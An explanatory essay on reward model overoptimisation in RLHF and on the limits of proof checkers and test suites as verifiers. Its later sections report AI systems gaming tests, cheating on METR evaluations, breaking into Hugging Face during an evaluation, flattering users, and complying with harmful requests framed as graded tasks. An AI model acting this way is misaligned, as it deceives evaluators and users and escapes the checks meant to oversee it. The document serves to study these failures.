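The regulation simulator could count points because its makers had listed what earned them. Nobody can write such a list for a helpful answer or a good short story, but people can usually say which of two they prefer. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the standard way of turning a language model into a chatbot, relies on such comparisons. Developers collect them, train a reward model to predict them, then train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Nobody looks at most of the answers in that last step, so the reward model's mistakes go uncorrected.

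### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of the next word. Write R(x, y) for the score it gives to answer y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians, turns a pair of scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₂) − R(x, y₁)))

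When two answers have equal scores, the probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73%, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of their log probabilities. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to the same prompt does not change these probabilities.

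A reward model never fits human preferences perfectly, partly because people disagree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human annotators typically agree with each other on 60% to 75% of comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models of three sizes on human comparisons of summaries. The models correctly predicted between 66% and 71% of the human choices that were not in their training data.

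### Two ways to optimise against the score

The simplest method, *best-of-n sampling*, has the language model write n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model gradually so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Both methods change which answers the user gets. *KL divergence*, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures the size of this change. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the optimised policy π is to give it than the starting policy π₀, then average over the answers that π gives:

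KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical. If π always gives an answer that π₀ gives 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6.

For best-of-n it depends only on n. Rank all possible answers by score and let u be the fraction that an answer beats. Best-of-n makes an answer at rank u more likely by a factor of nuⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

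KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula assumes that no two answers tie, and is otherwise an upper limit. For best-of-1,000 it gives 6.91 − 1.00 ≈ 5.9.

In reinforcement learning, developers usually subtract a *KL penalty* from the reward:

R(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

On average the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The answers that people compared usually came from the starting policy or resemble its output, so the reward model should be most accurate near that policy.

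### The gold-model experiment

Finding out how far optimisation can go before answers get worse requires judging answers at many stages, and the differences between stages are small. Paying people for that many judgements would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead of people used a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its score as the true value.

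The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers set aside 10% for testing and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, so all were smaller than the gold model, much as any reward model is simpler than human judgement. The researchers then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

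The gold score rose at first and later fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, measured from the starting policy's average, followed

best-of-n: d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy.

For best-of-n, the gold score peaks where its slope, a − 2bd, is zero. This happens at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b ln d, so the gold score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals bd. It then falls more slowly than for best-of-n, with the gain disappearing at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

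Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. These are invented values, but they show how slowly d grows with n:

| Answers compared | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues found the two formulas by trying out different ones, which is usually a reason for some suspicion. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results of a later experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0 and so can't be right when d is very small.

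Independent, normally distributed noise alone wouldn't make the gold score fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall, and so most of b, to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation reaches answers unlike those in the comparisons. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times didn't.

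Two other results are less intuitive. A language model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

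Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods, even though it gives tidy curves within a single method.

The gold model stands in for human judgement, but it is also a model and can be wrong. One of the test prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34, which is the expected pattern. But best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which the gold model wrongly scored above the sponge, at 0.55. Results for single questions are noisy.

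### Do the 2022 curves still hold?

Researchers have repeatedly found the same rise and fall with other models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced it with a proxy of 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model of 6.7 billion. The formula for reinforcement learning also fits *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which adjusts the language model directly towards the answers people preferred, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

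Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of more comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives one. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the quality of any others. If true quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M answers is on average at most √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean, which limits the gain however the developers optimise. The limit is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by little more than a third.

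Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with √(ln M), which accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, plain ln M fitted about equally well. In their theory, the KL divergence that developers allow should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They selected or reweighted answers that a language model had already written, and didn't train the language model itself.

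In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) did train it, and their results match the 2022 findings less well. Their reward models were language models that read two short stories and named the better one. Some answered immediately, while others reasoned in writing first. The gold model, with 32 billion parameters, was trained on readers' votes on Reddit and agreed with 79% of the votes held out from training. Another language model wrote the stories, two at a time, and was trained with DPO on the judge's choices.

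A judge's accuracy on ordinary examples was a poor guide to what happened when a writer was trained against it. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately trained a writer with a higher peak gold rating. Even among reasoning judges, one with 79.2% accuracy gave better training than a later version with 82.3%. The written reasoning may not be why the reasoning judges did worse, because the researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently.

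Unlike in 2022, the size of the writer also mattered. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, a writer of 8 billion parameters peaked at around step 130 and one of 4 billion at around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best at about step 460. With a judge that answered immediately, larger writers did better. Raychev and colleagues also found that the weakest KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy gave the highest gold ratings of any they tried, so a strong penalty can lower gold ratings more than the over-optimisation it prevents would.

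The 2022 curves therefore still seem to have the right general shape, but their constants, and the finding about the language model's size, don't hold in every set-up. The writers and answer generators in these two 2026 experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models, and both experiments used a gold model in place of human judges. It is still unknown how far a current chatbot is from its own peak.

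### When a small divergence gives no protection

Developers use a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the starting one, hoping that this will limit harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that whether it does depends on how heavy-tailed the reward model's errors are. If they are heavy-tailed, a policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and almost no gain in true value.

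A policy can raise its score by very rarely giving an answer that the judge greatly overrates. Suppose the judge's error exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5) for x ≥ 1. The policy picks a threshold t, gives answers with errors above t a fraction 10/t of the time, and otherwise behaves as before.

| Threshold t | How often the policy gives such an answer | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
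|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | more than 16 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 1% | more than 16 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | more than 16 | 0.0002 |

The gain stays the same because the errors grow in proportion as the overrated answers become rarer. The KL divergence shrinks because extreme errors weren't that rare to begin with, so making them more common adds little divergence. In the last row, the policy behaves normally 99.999% of the time, so its average true value hardly changes unless the overrated answers are extraordinarily bad. If scores followed a normal distribution instead, a KL divergence of 0.12 could raise the average score by at most half a standard deviation.

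Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, then weakening the KL penalty raises the true value of the best policy without limit.

The theorem about bad policies proves only that they exist, not that training finds them. With an ordinary penalty on divergence, Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy reward and the divergence grow together. They are more worried about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed value, because once the reward is large, the policy can gain more by letting its normal answers get worse and making its rare hacks more extreme.

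To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 2. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. Samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling overrates. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.4. That is more than the divergence from picking the best of a million samples, and it would raise the average score by less than 0.03.

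This is good evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models. A stronger search might still find worse strings, and results from two 2023 models are weak evidence about later ones.

If errors are light-tailed, it is also unclear why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent of true value. In their example, true value follows a standard normal distribution. Answers within one point of the average get a normal error with standard deviation 2, and all others get no error. The score is right on average at every level of true value, and neither the true values nor the errors are heavy-tailed. But an answer that scores 10 is almost certainly mediocre with a huge error, because answers truly worth 10 are far rarer. Selecting hard for high scores therefore returns mediocre answers. OpenAI's reward models may also have had a heavier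 tail than the open ones, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge.

### Long answers, stock phrases and flattery

The answers that real reward models overrate often share a recognisable feature, the best-known being length. If longer answers in the comparisons tended to be more informative, the reward model may learn to score length itself highly, and training will then lengthen answers that were already long enough. Gao and colleagues had seen this in other experiments, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

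How outputs go wrong depends on what the reward measures. Eisenstein and colleagues found that summaries became too long when optimised for overall quality and too short when optimised for factual accuracy, presumably because shorter summaries contain fewer mistakes. Chatbots trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats.

Correcting for length alone didn't stop the decline in quality in the DPO experiments. The correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, and the decline may even have got worse. Smaller models relied on length more than larger ones.

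Raychev and colleagues found an extreme case of stock phrasing in one setting where the judge answered immediately. At the writer's peak, 94% of its stories had the same opening line. The gold model rated these stories highly. A reader who saw two of them would notice the repetition, but the gold model only compared one story with another and had no way to penalise it. When the researchers asked a different language model to compare the two kinds of writer at their peaks, the supposedly better kind won only 42 of 80 comparisons.

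*Sycophancy* means agreeing with users or flattering them whether or not they are right. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) classes it with excessive length, as a surface feature that goes with high ratings and is easier to produce than a better answer. The explanation is plausible, but sycophancy differs from length because the people making the comparisons may like being agreed with. If they do, the preference is in the labels, and a reward model that predicts the labels perfectly will reward flattery too. Experiments with a gold model can't detect this, because they treat the gold model's scores as the truth. Neither Gao and colleagues nor the two 2026 experiments measured sycophancy, so they don't show how much of it comes from over-optimisation and how much from what people reward.

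### Several judges instead of one

A natural defence is to train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree, as MOPO does with world models. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values and the order of the examples. They combined the models' scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

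Suppose all five models give one answer a score of 3, while another answer gets 9 from one model and 2 from the rest. Averaging favours the second answer, 3.4 to 3, because of the single outlying score. The cautious rule, which compares the lowest scores, favours the first, 3 to 2.

When a gold model scored the results of best-of-12,500 sampling, the ensembles' final score was about 30% higher than a single proxy's. It was about 75% higher when the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n, the gold score did not decline under the two cautious rules, but it did under plain averaging when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules still needed a KL penalty, but a weight of 0.01 was enough. A single proxy needed 0.2, which noticeably lowered its final score.

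Running several reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling* got similar gold scores with three separate reward models and with one shared network that had three output layers.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic, probably in part because they used real human comparisons. They trained five language models from scratch and made five reward models from each. All 25 had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Ensembles that mixed reward models built on different language models did better than ensembles built on a single one, whose members tended to overrate the same answers. But even the mixed ensembles didn't stop the overlong summaries or the formulaic chatbot answers, because all the members had learned those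 preferences from the same comparisons and there was no disagreement to penalise.

### Fresh labels

Another defence is to stop treating the reward model as fixed. Developers optimise for a while, collect comparisons of the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k rounds that each cover a distance of d/k:

k × (d/k) × (a − b ln(d/k)) = d(a − b ln d + b ln k)

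The gain over a single round is b × d × ln k. Four rounds would put the peak four times as far out and four times as high. That is surely too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail for large k.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports four rounds of RLHF on a small language model of 410 million parameters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but for most methods the improvements tailed off after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the language model from its original state each round was the safest choice, because a language model that had already over-optimised often failed to recover with further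 training.

The labels in Wolf and colleagues' experiment came from a gold model with 7 billion parameters. Human labellers, unlike the gold model, can get tired or be fooled into rewarding something that doesn't meet their own standard. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. More labels from the same people, looking from the same angle, would have kept rewarding this behaviour.

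## What happens when the judge is a proof checker or a test suite?

A verifier can check some answers without a human labeller or a reward model. For a mathematical proof, the verifier is a proof checker. For code, it is usually a test suite, which runs the code and compares the results with the correct ones. Developers now train language models on many such tasks, using a method called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. Length and flattery, which can raise the score from a reward model, don't raise the score from a verifier.

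A proof checker is about as reliable as a fixed model can be. But someone still has to translate the problem into a form it can check, and most of the trouble with proof checkers starts with that translation.

### What Lean's kernel certifies

Much of this work uses Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program at its core, the *kernel*, checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms.

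The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Mathematicians call the translation of ordinary mathematics into a language like Lean *formalisation*, or *autoformalisation* when an AI system does it. A mistake in the translation is a specification gap, and the kernel will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Subtraction is a common source of such mistakes. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another must give a natural number. Lean returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, so 2 − 3 = 0. This convention is harmless as long as the person writing the statement remembers it.

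*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a problem in which something was left out by mistake. The set M contains a² + 1 for every positive whole number a, so it starts 2, 5, 10, 17. The set N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive whole number b. The task is to show that N contains every number in M and at least one other.

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
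| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| b² − 4b + 5 with Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

In ordinary arithmetic N consists of 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, so the claim is true. In Lean, b² − 4b is 0 for the first three values of b, so N no longer contains 1 or 2. Since M still contains 2, the formal statement is false and even a perfect prover could not prove it.

Division can go wrong in the same way. *Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) gives the example of formalising "3/2 = 1.5". If the translator doesn't specify the number type, Lean may treat the numbers as natural numbers and round the quotient down. The resulting statement, 3/2 = 1, is easy to prove but doesn't match the intended meaning.

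A mistranslation can also make a hard problem trivial. A problem shortlisted for the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns an infinite sequence of the letters a and b that repeats every N places and no sooner. An early version in the benchmark CombiBench expressed "no sooner" as a requirement that the sequence not repeat after any number of places smaller than N. That includes 0, and moving any sequence by 0 places leaves it unchanged. No sequence can meet that requirement, so the problem's assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover could finish the problem in a few steps without any reasoning about sequences. CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

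### The audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined how common such faults are in five collections of problems that researchers use to compare AI provers: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Several of these exist in competing versions, so the audit covered 13 versions with about 10,000 problems in all.

They wrote programs that look for danger signs, such as a subtraction of natural numbers where nothing guarantees that the result isn't negative. The programs produced 4,833 findings. Most are only warnings, and many of the flagged statements may be fine. For 398 of the findings, the programs also produced mechanical evidence of a fault, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its assumptions contradict each other.

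The audit counted some faults more than once, because the 13 versions overlap heavily and two of the miniF2F versions contain exactly the same formal statements. About half of the certified faults are 199 entries in ProverBench that the programs flagged for relying on something that Lean accepts without proof, so neither total is an error rate. In the full version of FormalMath, the programs certified 141 faults in 5,560 problems, or about one for every 40.

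The real number of faults could still be much higher, because these programs can't detect a valid formal statement of the wrong problem. A 1983 Olympiad question asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal, but several versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. The Lean code looks normal, so a reader would have to compare it with the original question to notice the omission.

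Such comparisons are difficult even for experts. The audit lists a linear algebra exercise where ProofNet left out the textbook's condition that a space is finite-dimensional, and says that the theorem needs this condition. But ProofNet's version is still true, because the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions if one assumes the axiom of choice, as Lean does.

Faults in problem statements can raise or lower an AI prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems with certified faults that made them impossible, and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had solved none of the faulty versions but solved three of the corrected ones, and Kimina-Prover-8B went from none to two. Faults raised scores on ProofNet, where some statements were easier than the originals. The provers' success rates fell when the researchers switched to a version that people had corrected.

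The two effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that a benchmark is sound. The experiment with 20 problems shows only the direction of the effect, because the researchers chose problems that nobody could have solved. They didn't estimate how much any prover's published score would change if every fault were fixed.

The software around the kernel can fail too. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed only because a bug in Lean kept the kernel from checking them in the normal way. Lean's developers have fixed the bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward, but three proofs are weak evidence for such a broad claim.

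### Who checks the statement?

A natural response is to have an AI system compare each formal statement with the original. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 problems whose errors they already knew. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. It was much better at detecting wrong definitions than changes to the main claim. It can help decide what a person should check, but it can't replace that person's review.

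Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) encountered the same weakness in a real project, described in *AI4SLT*. They supervised Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for about 500 hours while it helped them write 30,000 lines of Lean on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a system that has learned from examples will do on new ones.

Three of the project's formal statements were false, although they had survived several rounds of review by the AI. One used a rectangle's area as an upper limit on the area under a curve that could rise above the rectangle. In all three cases, the agent kept reporting that the proof was unfinished and proposed ever larger changes to the proof's structure. The humans eventually discovered the errors by finding counterexamples.

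Zhang and colleagues say the most dangerous failure is a proof of a false statement, but these cases were milder. A false formal statement has no proof unless Lean itself is faulty, so the agent's repeated failures were a useful warning. Zhang and colleagues now recommend rechecking the statement after such failures. There is no similar warning when a formal statement is true but easier than the one its author intended.

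This seems to have happened with one of the hundreds of open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, worked without human help to prove the formal version of number 124 in an online database of his problems. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, that version was weaker than what Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The proof was valid but did not solve the intended problem.

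The episode also shows that a strong prover can help find specification gaps, since an easy proof of a supposedly hard problem is a good reason to reread the statement. The same work on Erdős's problems turned up other mistakes, including one where the condition "m is not zero" should have been "n is not zero".

To check what a formal project's main theorem says, a reviewer needs to read only its statement and the definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly, because the kernel has already checked the proofs. Yanahama and Sannai wrote a program that picks these out. For one theorem about Fourier series, it cut the number of items to review from 1,963 to 5. In a cryptography project that consists largely of definitions, the average reduction was only 27%. Their method assumes that Lean's standard library is correct, and they measured the number of items to review, not the time reviewers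 saved.

### The dispute over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

Even a correct formal theorem may not be enough if people want to rely on the written proof that accompanies it. This is the subject of a dispute about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time is one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that such a flow can break down, and released a paper in ordinary mathematical English and a proof in Lean.

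In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof doesn't validate the paper. They begin with a much simpler claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately bad proof says that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is ever negative in that range. The claim is true but the proof is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the supposed factorisation equals −1.

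They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound, when the AI had replaced it.

Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how success is measured. The AI revises its Lean code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem, and Lean doesn't compare that proof with the written one. The AI is meant to translate the written proof faithfully, but any valid proof of the theorem meets the proxy objective. If the written argument contains a mistake, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

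In OpenAI's case, they found that the paper and the Lean code differ in the intermediate steps. One step starts from a function F of two variables and looks for a second function whose rate of change in a certain direction is F. The proof needs a bound on the size of this second function and its first m derivatives. In the paper, the bound depends on the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker because it assumes more about F, using the first m + 5 derivatives.

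The difference comes from how each proof sums an infinite series. Both proofs split F into waves of frequency k. Each additional bounded derivative of F weakens the high-frequency waves by another factor of about k. Recovering the second function can strengthen each wave by a factor of up to about k, which cancels the gain from one derivative. The waves therefore shrink like 1/k³ with the paper's four extra derivatives and like 1/k⁴ with the Lean proof's five.

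In two dimensions, the number of waves with a frequency near k is roughly proportional to k, so the totals behave like the sum of 1/k² in the paper and the sum of 1/k³ in Lean. Both sums are finite, so four extra derivatives seem to be enough if the paper is right about how much the waves can grow. Lean has checked a more cautious version of the step, which neither verifies the paper's version nor counts against it.

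Bastounis and colleagues' other main example is a limit on a quantity involving pressure. The Lean code proves a different limit by a substantially different argument, and they say the two limits are hard to compare. They expect to find more mismatches, and think it very likely that OpenAI's related proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, also has them, though they haven't examined that proof in the same detail.

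They say they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. Their examples concern intermediate steps, and they don't argue that the final formal theorem misstates the Navier-Stokes problem. A misstatement there would be far more serious, because the Lean code would then prove something else.

But they go too far in claiming that we learn nothing about a written proof from a correct formal one. If the theorem were false, the written proof would have to contain an error. A valid proof of a faithful formal theorem rules out that possibility, but it doesn't show that each written step follows from the last. In describing its code, OpenAI promises formalisations of the paper's "results", which could mean only the main theorems or every lemma as well. Mathematicians who want to reuse the paper's methods need the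 lemmas, so the paper still needs ordinary peer review.

### Is faithful translation impossible for a computer?

Bastounis and colleagues also claim, much more broadly, that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem. Their argument starts with a textbook that defines n as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

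The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if n does. The equation x + y = n, for example, has the solution x = n, y = 0 for every n, so there is no smallest n without a solution, and the textbook's definition doesn't give a number. Lean's library defines the smallest member of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. A careless translation therefore sets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof.

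A translator that never makes this mistake would have to know whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide this in every case when the equations have at least nine unknowns besides n. Even a program given answers to the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever stop, could not do so. They then build harder versions of the definition that would defeat even more powerful hypothetical computers. Their phrase "any computational problem" means any problem at a finite level of this hierarchy of difficulty.

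The theorem rules out a computer translator that, for every possible text, either produces a faithful translation or correctly declares that none exists. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", or one that works only on texts where every definition makes sense. In the textbook example, the translator could also add the assumption that n exists and tell the author. The theorem doesn't show that a computer would be unable to translate any particular paper, including OpenAI's. It also gives no reason to think that human translators can do what computers can't.

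Current systems have more ordinary problems. In spring 2026 Meta said it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who looked at the results and disputed this. Jack McCarthy said that Meta reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book, but that he couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent said that the parts of an algebraic geometry book the system had proved were exactly those already in Lean's library.

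These are a few critical comments from one forum discussion, so they aren't a measurement of the whole project. But Meta had checked its translations for faithfulness, mostly with other AI systems, and the checks evidently missed errors that experts found quickly. Such errors will be harder to find in longer projects. Bastounis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. Yanahama and Sannai's approach would help someone who only wants to know what the final theorem says, but not someone who wants to compare all those lines with a written proof.

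### Test suites and the score of a coding agent

A proof covers every case its statement describes, while a test suite covers only the cases somebody thought to include. A program that gives the wrong answer for 1% of possible inputs will pass 100 randomly chosen tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a coding agent writes ten such programs, with unrelated errors, the chance that at least one passes is about 99%. More attempts make a pass more likely without making any of the programs better.

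Coding agents can also run commands and read and change files, often on the same computer as the tests. Krakovna and colleagues' warning that a capable system might alter its own reward applies here, because the score may depend on files the agent can access. An agent may then find a way to pass without solving the task.

This caused difficulties for METR (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR usually summarises a model's ability as a *50% time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

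METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Its usual rule is to count such attempts as failures. R&D World gives the results under that rule and two others:

| How METR counted attempts with detected cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

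The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest solely because METR treated the same attempts differently. Leaving them out removed the evidence from several of the longest tasks, which matter most for a model this capable. The 71-hour estimate had a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end of which is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

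Counting cheating as failure best measures what the model can be relied on to do. It may understate what the model could do honestly, because the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating. Counting cheating as success assumes that it could have solved all of them, which is very unlikely. If METR's detectors missed some of the cheating, even 11.3 hours is too high as a measure of honest work. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post.

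### Training on faulty tasks

A model could learn to cheat from its training tasks. If a task is impossible as written, or its tests are badly made, gaming the test may be the only behaviour that training rewards. OpenAI's agents drew attention to this possibility in July 2026 when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation.

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic researchers led by Richard Qi investigated test gaming in August 2026 by training a version of Claude, which they called "Hacker Opus", on the worst training environments they could find. It learned to game tests, and the habit spread to other graded tasks, including a simulation of the conditions behind the Hugging Face incident.

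In tests that had nothing to do with hacking, benchmarks or grading, Hacker Opus behaved no worse than the ordinary model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers presented a harmful request as a graded task, it sometimes complied.

Earlier work had suggested the damage might be much wider. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also gave dangerous advice and praised Hitler. Astral Codex Ten suggests a possible reason for the difference. In Evans's experiments, a model that wrote insecure code for a cybersecurity class didn't become worse in general, so an innocent explanation for the behaviour seems to limit the damage. Perhaps Hacker Opus treated gaming a test as just a way to get through training, but this is a guess that the Hacker Opus experiment didn't test.

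The blog also reports a suggestion from John Schulman, one of the researchers behind the gold-model experiment. On the blog's reading, he divides graded tasks by the type of grader. Models can hack an automatic grader, but they can only flatter or steer a judge that applies looser written criteria. Models may treat people more like the second type, in which case they would mislead users more subtly than they cheat on tests. This fits the experiments with reward models, where the usual faults were long answers and stock phrases.

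If the Anthropic result holds for other models, it is somewhat reassuring about ordinary conversation but less so about programming. A software project usually has its own test suite, and it is often clear from the agent's context that somebody will use those tests to judge its work. Real programming may therefore look a lot like the graded tasks to which the habit spread.

### How often do models game their tests?

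One way to measure the behaviour is to set tests that no honest solution can pass. Every pass is then a sign of cheating, and nobody has to judge the agent's intentions. NIST, the US standards agency, describes work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

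Real tasks are usually possible, so these results show what models do when they can't succeed honestly, not how often they cheat in normal use. NIST also reports that the company Scale AI caught models searching the internet for the answers to ordinary benchmark questions. When the company blocked their access to the site that hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.

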